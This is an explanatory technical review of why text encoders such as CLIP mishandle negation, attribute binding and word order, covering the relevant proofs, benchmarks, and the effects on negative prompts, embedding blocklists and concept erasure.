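# How text encoders mishandle negation, attribute binding and word order, and what this means for negative prompts, embedding blocklists and concept removal

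## How text encoders work and where safety mechanisms use them

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. Search engines use these vectors to find documents on a subject, image generators use them to determine what to draw, and safety filters use them to recognise material that a system should refuse. The downstream software works only with the vectors. A filter can therefore distinguish two descriptions only if the encoder kept the difference between them and the filter's calculation depends on the part of the vector that holds it.

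Most of the trouble comes from negation, attribute binding and word order. Negation fails when an encoder gives "a street with parking" and "a street with no parking" nearly the same vector. The second phrase is then scored as though it asked for parking, an error that researchers call affirmation bias. Attribute binding means keeping track of which property belongs to which object, and it fails when an encoder cannot distinguish "the black jacket and the blue sky" from "the blue jacket and the black sky". Word order fails when "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get similar vectors. The jacket and horse pairs come from *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), whose title refers to models treating a description as an unordered collection of the things it mentions.

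The jacket sentences differ from each other only in word order, as do the horse sentences, so an encoder that records only which words occur (a bag-of-words encoder) can't distinguish the sentences in either set. It could still tell the two parking sentences apart because it records the word "no". But it could not tell "a dog and no cat" from "a cat and no dog", because it doesn't record what the "no" applies to. An encoder can therefore mishandle negation either because it gives too little weight to the negating word or because it doesn't link that word to its object.

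### From words to vectors

The most influential encoder in this literature is CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the text network. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. Each token gets a starting vector, and the vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from other tokens into every token's vector. The output is one vector per token, called a token embedding.

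Because of the mixing, the vector for "dog" in "no dog" can differ from the vector for "dog" in "a dog". Whether it differs in a useful way depends on training and on word position, because attention in CLIP's text encoder lets each token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In "dogs are not allowed", the vector for "dogs" therefore cannot reflect the "not", which can affect only the vectors from "not" onwards.

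Many applications need a single vector for the whole text, called the pooled embedding. CLIP adds a marker at the end of every text, takes the final vector at that marker, and projects it into a space shared with images. Because the marker comes last, its vector can include information from everything before it. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three other methods in *Sentence-BERT*: the average of all token vectors, the vector of a special first token, and the largest value in each coordinate. They made the average their default. Several recent encoders have returned to using the vector at the end of the text, including the one that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built from a large language model in *Qwen3 Embedding*. With all these methods, the pooled embedding has the same length whether the text has three words or sixty.

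### Comparing two embeddings

The usual score for how well two embeddings match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

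Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but an example with two can show why a similarity filter has trouble with negation. Suppose the first coordinate measures how much a text is about dogs, and the second is positive when the text describes its subject as present and negative when it describes it as absent. Let "a dog" be (4, 1), "no dog" be (4, −1) and "a bicycle" be (0, 1). The cosine of "a dog" with "no dog" is (16 − 1)/17, or about 0.88, and its cosine with "a bicycle" is 1/√17, or about 0.24. A filter that blocks any text whose cosine with "a dog" is above 0.8 will therefore also block "no dog".

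The sign of the second coordinate in these vectors encodes whether there is a dog, and a simple classifier trained on that coordinate would never make a mistake. Cosine similarity sums over all coordinates, so the large topic coordinate outweighs the small presence coordinate.

Real encoders produce scores like this. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a strong general-purpose sentence encoder, to measure how similar other sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with the original.

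### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP gets its embeddings from contrastive training, which rewards the model for telling true pairs of items from false ones. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of N images with their captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, from a collection of 400 million pairs found on the internet.
2. Run the images through the image encoder and the captions through the text encoder, and scale every pooled embedding to length 1.
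3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. With a batch of that size this gives about 1.07 billion scores, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs.
4. For each image, turn its scores into probabilities over all the captions, and penalise the model for any probability that it puts on the wrong ones. Do the same for each caption over all the images.
5. Adjust both encoders to lower the penalty, and move on to the next batch.

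With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned constant that sets how sharply the probabilities react to the scores, the penalty on the image side is

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The full loss is the average of this and its mirror image for captions.

The sum in the denominator runs over the other captions in the batch, so those captions determine what the encoder has to learn. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, the other captions describe unrelated pictures, such as a kitchen, a football match or a used car. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to rule out nearly all of them. The encoder would need to record which one eats the other if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", but that caption almost never appears. Similarly, the pairing of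 colours in "a blue jacket under a black sky" would affect the loss only if the same batch contained "a black jacket under a blue sky".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard test collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and had several models match the captions with images. Most models lost very little accuracy, which shows that a model can do this task well without using word order. The team hypothesizes that training makes models ignore order. The shuffling experiment doesn't quite show this, but a second experiment strengthens the case. The team trained CLIP further with hard negatives, which are near-miss wrong answers, in this case captions whose words had been swapped. CLIP became clearly better at order and binding.

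OpenAI first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise image categories three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only an unordered bag of the caption's words. Keeping the bag of words but switching to matching images with captions made learning another four times more efficient. The team deliberately chose this easier task because predicting exact wording took a lot of computation and did little to improve object recognition.

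Negation is also hard to learn because negating words are rare in the training data. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who caption pictures describe what is visible and seldom what is absent. When negating words do occur, they often have nothing to do with the picture. One of the paper's examples is "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings", from which an encoder could not learn what "without" means in a picture.

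### How sentence encoders are trained

Developers train a sentence encoder on text alone, so that texts with similar meanings get similar pooled embeddings. They do this to make comparison fast. Reimers and Gurevych started from BERT, a language network that compares two sentences most accurately when it processes them together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences that way takes almost 50 million runs of the network, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Encoding each sentence once and comparing the embeddings took about five seconds. But because the network then processes each sentence separately, it cannot compare them word by word to detect a "not".

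Reimers and Gurevych trained the encoder on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The data therefore included contradictions, but the objective was for a small classifier to predict the label from the two vectors and their difference. The classifier can do this even when contradictory sentences have a high cosine similarity. They then evaluated the encoder against human ratings of how related two sentences are, and a sentence is closely related to its own negation.

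Newer encoders are mostly trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, but one that compares text with text instead of images with text. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about 150 million pairs written by a language model, then on labelled data and about 12 million of the better synthetic pairs. Their loss compares each correct pair with other texts in the batch and with hard negatives. In search, hard negatives are usually texts on the right topic that don't contain the answer. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), for instance, takes them from a set range of ranks in search results, so they need not state the opposite of the correct text.

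One detail of the Qwen3 loss may even make negation harder for the model to learn. The loss ignores any supposed wrong answer that scores more than 0.1 above the right one, to avoid penalizing the model for correct answers that nobody labelled. A passage that reverses a statement in almost the same words could well score that high, and the rule would then drop it from training. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

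### Where safety mechanisms take in a description

Four kinds of safety mechanism start from an encoded description of what to avoid.

A negative prompt is a second text that tells an image generator what to leave out. Most generators are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the software steers the image towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. To keep dogs out of an image, the user therefore writes "dog" as the negative prompt, not "no dog". *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) treats negative prompting as the standard baseline for keeping a concept out of an image. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that builds in the same kind of steering with a fixed signal for unsafe content.

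An embedding blocklist compares the embeddings of prompts or outputs with those of forbidden concepts and blocks any that are too close. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes one for image-generation prompts. It catches rewordings that a list of forbidden words would miss, and an operator can add a concept without retraining.

Similarity gates embed two texts, compute the cosine between the embeddings and compare it with a fixed threshold (Frias, 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*). LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that discards a document as redundant when its cosine with another document reaches 0.95. A guard in a production system that Frias audited flags a rewritten instruction only when its cosine with the original falls below 0.60.

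Concept erasure changes the generator itself so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Some methods retrain the model to steer away from the concept or to map it to a harmless, more generic one, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes. Others compute new weights directly. The method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) does this from encoded descriptions of the concepts to erase, the concepts to replace them with and the concepts to leave alone.

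### Pooled embeddings for filters, token embeddings for generators

Gates and most blocklists use the pooled embedding, while most image generators use the token embeddings. A failure shown in one may not occur in the other, and much of the evidence about CLIP concerns only pooled embeddings.

At several points in the generator's network, each region of the unfinished image produces a query vector $q$. Two matrices of learned weights turn every token embedding $c_i$ into a key $k_i=W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i=W_v c_i$. The network compares the region's query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and updates the region with the weighted sum of the values. This is cross-attention, and *Empty SPACE* edits $W_k$ and $W_v$. Some newer generators drop the separate step and let image and text tokens attend to one another in a common sequence. In either design "black",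 "jacket", "blue" and "sky" arrive as separate vectors, so the image model can try to match each colour to its object, which a gate that receives only one pooled vector cannot do.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's embedding with an average of the embeddings that the same word gets in the same position in unrelated sentences. This keeps the word and its position but removes the information the encoder had added from the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images that an automated judge rated on a par with those from the full embeddings, including for prompts about counting, spatial relations and attribute binding. So the image model does much of the binding. They do not name negation among their prompt categories, and it may well behave differently.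 If the image model makes little use of context in the embeddings, even a better encoder that correctly marks "dog" as negated may not change the picture.

Unlike other blocklists, Latent Guard uses the forbidden concept as a query to weight the prompt's token embeddings before combining them into the single vector that it compares with the concept. In "a man gets murdered", for example, the word "murdered" can outweigh the rest.

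The generators' encoders have also changed. The original Stable Diffusion used CLIP's token embeddings, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The next generation added T5, an encoder trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders, while FLUX.1 takes its token embeddings from T5 and uses CLIP only for a pooled embedding that adjusts the whole image model. Most recent systems use a language model, often one that also handles images. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), that model family uses a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The small Klein version that Spingarn and colleagues tested uses Qwen3 instead. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) reports that the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit uses the last-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-VL.

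When a generator also takes in a pooled embedding, the embedding seems to matter little. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical generators with and without one. On DPG-Bench, which tests how closely images follow detailed prompts, the generator scored 84.66 with the pooled embedding and 85.98 without it. With a larger network between the text encoder and the image model, the two versions scored almost the same, at 86.33 and 86.37.

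## Proofs about what a single similarity score can express

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders mishandle binding and negation because of the geometry of comparing two vectors by the angle between them. If they are right, no training will fix these errors, whereas better captions and more hard negatives should fix them if the cause is the training data. In the abstract, they say they prove that no CLIP-like space can represent any two of these at once: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation.

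### The four conditions

The proof assumes a simplified world that favours the encoder. This world contains M objects, where M is at most the number of embedding dimensions, and no object is a subtype of another. Each object has one representative image and one text. Every embedding has length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The encoders are injective, so they never give two different inputs the same vector. Kang and colleagues reason that if no ideal space exists for this simplified world, none exists for the real one.

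Below, $I(x)$ is the embedding of an image of object $x$, $T(x)$ is the embedding of its text, $x_a$ is object $x$ with attribute $a$, $g$ is a location or spatial relation, and $\neg x$ is "not x".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Content | An image matches the names of the objects in it better than other names | $I(x,y)\cdot T(x) > I(x,y)\cdot T(z)$ |
| 1.2 Content | A red car is more like a black car than like a different object | $I(x_a)\cdot I(x_b) > I(x_a)\cdot I(y)$ |
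| 2.2 Binding | A red car matches "red" better than a black car does | $I(x_a)\cdot T(a) > I(x_b)\cdot T(a)$ |
| 2.3 Binding | Swapping the attributes of two objects changes the embedding | $I(x_a,y_b)\cdot I(x_b,y_a) < 1$ |
| 3.2 Space | Changing the relation between two objects changes the embedding | $I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_2,y) < 1$ |
| 3.3 Space | Images that share a relation are more alike than images that don't | $I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_1,z) > I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_2,z)$ |
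| 4.1 Negation | A text is less like its own negation than any other text is | $T(x)\cdot T(\neg x) < T(y)\cdot T(\neg x)$ |
| 4.2 Negation | An image of x matches "not x" worse than it matches any other text | $I(x)\cdot T(\neg x) < I(x)\cdot T(y)$ |
| 4.3 Negation | "Not x" and "not y" are more alike than "x" and "y" | $T(x)\cdot T(y) < T(\neg x)\cdot T(\neg y)$ |

Conditions 2.1 and 3.1, which the table leaves out, likewise require that a change of attribute or location change the embedding.

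### The binding proof

The proof begins with the question of where an image of two objects should go. It should lie close to both objects and far from all the others, so Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$v\cdot I(x^1)+v\cdot I(x^2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M}v\cdot I(x^j) \;=\; v\cdot\Big(2\,I(x^1)+2\,I(x^2)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}I(x^j)\Big)$$

They assume the last sum, over all the objects, is about zero. The best $v$ then points along $I(x^1)+I(x^2)$, which gives their first lemma, that the embedding of two objects is the sum of the single-object embeddings, scaled to length 1.

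Colour comes next. Condition 1.2 keeps a red car close to cars in general, and Condition 2.2 pulls it towards the text "red". Kang and colleagues therefore write

$$I(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,I(x)+p\,T(a)$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ makes the length 1. For two objects that are equally related to red, such as a car and a ball, $p$ is the same. By the first lemma, a scene with $x$ in colour $a$ and $y$ in colour $b$ then points along

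$$(1-\delta)\big(I(x)+I(y)\big)+p\,T(a)+q\,T(b)$$

where $q$ does for $b$ what $p$ does for $a$. Swapping the colours leaves this sum as it was, which violates Condition 2.3.

For example, suppose a vector's four coordinates stand for red, blue, cube and sphere. A red cube is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene with both is their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue cube (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red sphere (1, 0, 0, 1) have the same sum. The cosine between the two scenes is therefore 1, and no threshold or classifier could tell them apart.

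CLIP comes fairly close to this picture. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tried to rebuild CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes by adding one vector for each colour and each kind of object. The sums accounted for up to 84% of the variance in the text embeddings and 71% in the image embeddings. Adding one vector for each whole object, such as "red cube", raised these figures to 92% and 84%.

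### Why the proof does not rule out binding

Kang and colleagues derive their sums from the optimum of an objective, but the conditions are only inequalities, which an embedding can satisfy without being at that optimum. Condition 2.3 is especially weak. It follows from the assumption that encoders are injective, because two different unit vectors always have a cosine below 1. The contradiction comes from the formula for coloured objects, which adds the same colour vector to every object.

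Adding a fifth coordinate removes it. Suppose red and cube each have the value 1, blue and sphere each have the value −1, and an object's fifth coordinate is half the product of its two values. The red cube is then (1, 0, 1, 0, ½) and the blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 1, ½), so the first scene is their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The second scene, with a blue cube and a red sphere, is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1). The cosine between the scenes falls from 1 to 0.6. If the text "red cube" has the same vector as the red cube, it scores 0.75 with the first scene and 0.45 with the second.

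These vectors satisfy the content and binding conditions, and each scene is still the sum of its objects, so the first lemma still holds. The construction also works for more colours and shapes if each colour has a different number and so does each shape. If $\kappa$ is a colour's number and $\sigma$ is a shape's, swapping colours $a$ and $b$ between objects $x$ and $y$ changes the last coordinate in proportion to $(\kappa_a-\kappa_b)(\sigma_x-\sigma_y)$, which is never zero because the numbers differ.

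Kang and colleagues tested whether their result survives deviations from the formula by adding random noise to the vectors, and the two scenes still had a cosine of about 1. But the fifth coordinate is a systematic deviation, unlike random noise, and training can produce something like it. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, using a contrastive loss, cosine scores and hard negatives that included swapped attributes. The encoders learned to recognise objects whose combinations of attributes were absent from training. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training increased from 30% to 40%.

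The models that generalised best had embeddings that fitted a formula that multiplies concept vectors as well as adding them. When the team fitted the same formula to CLIP's embeddings, the formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects. So a cosine score can express binding, but CLIP has not learned embeddings that make it do so. Most of the scenes were strings of symbols and none was a natural photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how much data a real image encoder would need.

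The first lemma also has a gap. Kang and colleagues drop the sum over all objects on the grounds that random vectors in high dimensions are spread symmetrically. This symmetry makes the average of the vectors small, but the sum of M random unit vectors has a length of about √M. For 400 objects this is 20, while the term they keep has a length of about 2.8. The sum vanishes only for special arrangements, such as the evenly spaced one in their negation proof.

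The abstract also claims more than the body supports. The body argues that a space which meets Condition 1 cannot also meet Condition 2, 3 or 4, which covers only three of the six possible pairs. There is no proof, for example, that binding conflicts with negation when basic content is left aside.

The spatial argument has the same weakness as the one for binding. It uses three images of the same two objects, where the first shares a location with the second and a left-right relation with the third. The first image's embedding should therefore be displaced towards both of the others. This is impossible because the optimisation displaces the second and third in exactly opposite directions. If their displacements were perpendicular, the first could lie halfway between them.

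### The negation proof

For negation, the supplement spaces the M objects evenly, so every pair has a cosine of −1/(M−1). The text "not x" should match images of everything except x, and another optimisation places it opposite x, at $-I(x)$. Reversing two vectors does not change the angle between them, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are exactly as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures contain neither object. This violates Condition 4.3. With five objects, both cosines are −0.25, while "not chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of +0.25.

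Condition 4.1 requires "a dog" to be further from "no dog" than "a tax return" is. A reader may reject this, because anyone who uses embeddings to find texts on a topic wants the opposite. In the supplement, Kang and colleagues give a proof that doesn't depend on Condition 4.1 and instead uses the more reasonable requirement that "not x" match images of other objects better than images of x.

The proof also fails because "not x" doesn't have to lie exactly opposite x. If all negated texts share a direction $n$ that is perpendicular to every object, we can set $T(\neg x)=(-T(x)+n)/\sqrt{2}$. With five objects, "chair" and "not chair" then have a cosine of −0.71, "not chair" and "penguin" 0.18, and "not chair" and "not penguin" 0.38, which satisfies all three negation conditions. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found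 that CLIP's text encoder already has a direction that separates negated captions from ordinary ones.

### Negation as a region

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, also argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat", because the phrase covers everything from dogs to apples. In their proof, they consider a vector that scores at least $s$ with each of $m$ unrelated images without cats. If the image embeddings are mutually perpendicular, $s$ can be at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.1 for 100 images.

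This bound is correct, but it doesn't imply, as Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues conclude, that no vector can separate cat pictures from the rest by any margin, because the cut-off may be negative. If some vector ranks every cat picture above all other pictures, the reversed vector ranks all other pictures above every cat picture by the same gap.

Their method is more convincing than their proof. For a caption of the form "A but not N", it works as follows:

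1. A language model splits the caption into two affirmative texts, one for A and one for N.
2. CLIP encodes both, giving $e_a$ and $e_n$.
3. Around each embedding the method draws a cap, the set of all vectors whose cosine with it is at least a threshold $t$. The target is the region inside the cap of A and outside the cap of N.
4. The direction at the centre of that region becomes the new query, and images are ranked by their cosine with it.

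With $\theta$ for the angle between $e_a$ and $e_n$, and $\alpha=\arccos t$, that direction is

$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

The paper's equation has a plus sign before the second term, but its pseudocode has the minus sign that the geometry requires. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8 and $t$ is 0.9, the query is about $1.16\,e_a-0.21\,e_n$. Its cosine with N is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for A alone, and its cosine with A is still 0.99. At the same threshold, the formula moves the query towards N if the two texts have a cosine below 0.62.

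Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested the method on NegBench, a set of negation tests in which a model picks one of four captions for an image or uses negated queries to search for images. When the correct caption for a COCO photograph was negated, the original CLIP picked it 6.6% of the time, and CLIP with the new scoring picked it 71.8% of the time. Accuracy over all caption types rose from 39.2% to 66.3%. In search, the share of negated queries with a correct first result rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, about the same as for affirmative queries. The gain on negated captions was smaller for video clips, from 15.6% to 34.0%.

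When choosing between a finding and its negation for chest X-rays, a medical version of CLIP was right 45.5% of the time before the change, which is worse than guessing, and 67.4% after. GALIP, an image generator that takes a single text embedding, left out the unwanted object in 28.5% of images before the change and 60.9% after.

The method needs no training of CLIP, but the team fine-tuned the language model that splits the captions on small subsets of the benchmark's data and tuned the threshold for each dataset. More importantly, that language model identifies what the "not" applies to before CLIP encodes the texts. Although the method uses regions, the final score is still a cosine with one vector. The gains are therefore good evidence against the claim that one vector can't represent negation. CLIP's space contains usable vectors for many negated captions, but its text encoder doesn't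 map the captions to them.

### Limits that hold for any encoder

Some limits on a single score are rigorous. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions an embedding needs if some query must exist for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. Each query has to score its own set higher than everything else by at least $2\gamma$. They prove that the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

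$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Queries for different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a sphere has room for only a limited number of points that far apart. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, being able to retrieve any set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions, and any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

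Negation does not increase this requirement, since reversing a query selects the complement of its set. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for queries that exclude only the documents with all of $n$ listed properties. If documents have $N$ yes-or-no properties, vectors of dimension $N$ rank them correctly, because the score can rise with the number of listed properties a document lacks. But the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is only $2/\sqrt{nN}$, or 0.02 for ten listed properties out of a thousand.

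The hard queries in their paper require at least one option from each of several lists, such as "cotton or linen, and blue or green". They construct a family of these queries for which the dimension a single-vector model needs grows exponentially with the number of lists, while a method that keeps several vectors for each text needs only polynomial size. The construction is far from practical, since it already uses about 772 million properties with two lists. Still, on the team's shopping benchmark, which has the same kind of query, models with several vectors did about twice as well as single-vector models, even after both were fine-tuned.

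An encoder may not learn to produce suitable vectors even when they exist. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) compares single-vector encoders with vectors optimised directly for each search task. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder found 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries, but this performance did not carry over to new queries.

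### What this means for filters and classifiers

A filter with one threshold can accept everything close to a description or reject everything close to it. It can't exactly express "close to A and far from N", which takes two scores, each with its own threshold. In a combined score like the one in *SpaceVLM*, a strong match with A can make up for the presence of N. With the weights above, and before the query is scaled to length 1, an image that scores 0.30 with A and 0.25 with N gets 0.295. An image that scores 0.28 with A and 0.18 with N gets only 0.287, although it matches N less.

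The bound from *SpaceVLM* also limits filters that select images by what they lack. If unrelated images have cosine similarities of at most $c$ with one another, no text can score much above $\sqrt{c}$ with every image in a large set of them. For "a scene without weapons" to score 0.8 with every harmless image, those images would need an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 with one another. Encoding "weapon" and rejecting images that score high is safer, and it doesn't require the encoder to handle "without" correctly.

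These limits on a single similarity score don't necessarily apply to a classifier that reads the whole embedding. Kang and colleagues argue that a learned score can't fix CLIP because swapped scenes have the same embedding, but their argument holds only if the embeddings are exactly equal. In the five-coordinate example, a classifier that reads the last coordinate is always right. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes recover binding from CLIP's text embeddings and image embeddings separately.

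Kang and colleagues' remedy goes beyond the pooled embeddings by computing the cosine of every text token with every image patch. This gives a grid of 30 by 197 numbers, which they call a dense cosine similarity map. In the rows for words such as "left of" or "not", they use a fixed random pattern for each word, because CLIP's vectors for these words carry little useful information. A small convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 samples, then turns the grid into a score.

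| Test | Chance | CLIP | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, synthetic shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Binding, natural colours (NCD) | 50.0% | 63.1% | 95.7% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Negation, COCO photographs (NegBench) | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The gain is smallest on negation, and *SpaceVLM* reached 68.1% on that test with the same CLIP model. The dense maps also made the system worse at plain recognition, as accuracy at naming flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7%.

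To support their claim about learned scores, Kang and colleagues trained a small network on the two pooled embeddings alone, and it got 25.4% on WhatsUp, about chance. But while the convolutional network did well with the full dense maps, a small transformer given the same input got only 29.4%. A low score from a network with so little training is therefore weak evidence that the pooled embeddings lack the information.

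## Benchmark tests of image-text encoders

Suitable vectors for binding and negation can exist, and researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, to measure whether trained encoders produce them. A model typically receives an image with several captions, or a caption with several images, and its answer is the pair with the highest cosine similarity. The wrong options are hard negatives, so recognising the main objects is not enough to identify the correct pair.

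### Winoground and ARO

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items written by four experts. Each item has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if it prefers the right caption for each photograph, and the image test if it prefers the right photograph for each caption. CLIP passed the text test on 30.8% of items, the image test on 10.5%, and both on 8.0%. Random scoring would achieve 25%, 25% and 16.7%. People passed both tests on 85.5% of items.

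CLIP's image score is below chance, possibly because the model gives both captions nearly the same vector rather than because it reverses their meanings. If the vectors are nearly the same, the same photograph scores higher for both captions, and the model fails the item. Random scores would favour different photographs for the two captions half the time. CLIP's image score was zero when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background.

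CLIP did much better on a group of 26 items that includes "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where its text score was 80.8%, compared with 76.9% for people. Those two captions use different words, so even a bag-of-words encoder could tell them apart.

Winoground is small, and some of its items test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan et al., 2022) suggests that a main difficulty may be combining the image with the text, rather than understanding the language.

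Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger and narrower benchmark, ARO (attribution, relation and order). They took photographs with labelled objects from the Visual Genome collection, cropped them to the two relevant objects, and filled in sentence templates. This gave 23,937 items on relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse", and 28,748 on attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Each item has two captions, so chance is 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, and the paper gives its score on relations as 59% in one place and 63% in another. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88% on attributes but only 59% on relations, and gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

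In the order test, a model must pick the original caption over four rearrangements of it. CLIP did so for 46% of COCO captions, where chance is 20%, so it is not a strict bag-of-words model. The team's shuffling experiment confirms this. When the team shuffled all the words in the COCO captions, the share of photographs for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. The paper calls such losses "marginal", which understates CLIP's drop, although CLIP still kept about two thirds of its original score.

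NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captions with swapped words, seemed to fix most of these problems. It scored 81% on relations, 71% on attributes and 86% on COCO word order.

### Wrong captions that give themselves away

A reader can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well text-only models could choose the right caption in this way. It used one model that rates how plausible a statement is and another that checks grammar, and had each pick the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO, these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

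ARO's results for single relations suggest that NegCLIP learned to use such clues:

| Relation | Items | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47% | 99% |
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 86% |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 29% |

NegCLIP became almost perfect on "wearing", where swapping the objects usually gives nonsense, such as a shirt that wears a man. It got worse on "behind", where the swapped caption can be just as sensible, as with "the tree is behind the dog" and its reverse. Left and right make up about 65% of the relation items but barely affect the headline score, which gives each of the 48 relations equal weight. They are weaker evidence about NegCLIP in particular, since no model in the comparison scored above 52% on them.

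Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues:

1. ChatGPT rewrote captions of COCO photographs into false ones, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible. From "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" it made "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".
2. People checked the results against the photographs and removed any rewritten caption that was still true.
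3. The two text models rated both captions of every item. The team then discarded items until, for each size of gap between the ratings, the true caption had the higher rating as often as the false one.

After the third step, both blind models scored about 50%, which is chance. The method balances only the clues that these two models can detect, so another text model might still pick up others. The final set has 7,512 items in seven types.

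| Change that makes the caption false | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 93.1% | 99% |
| Attribute added | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99% |

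The models did worst on the swaps, which a bag-of-words encoder cannot detect. Size helped little with swapped objects. The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, got 62.2% of these right, about the same as the 151-million-parameter CLIP in the table. All 17 models date from 2023 or earlier.

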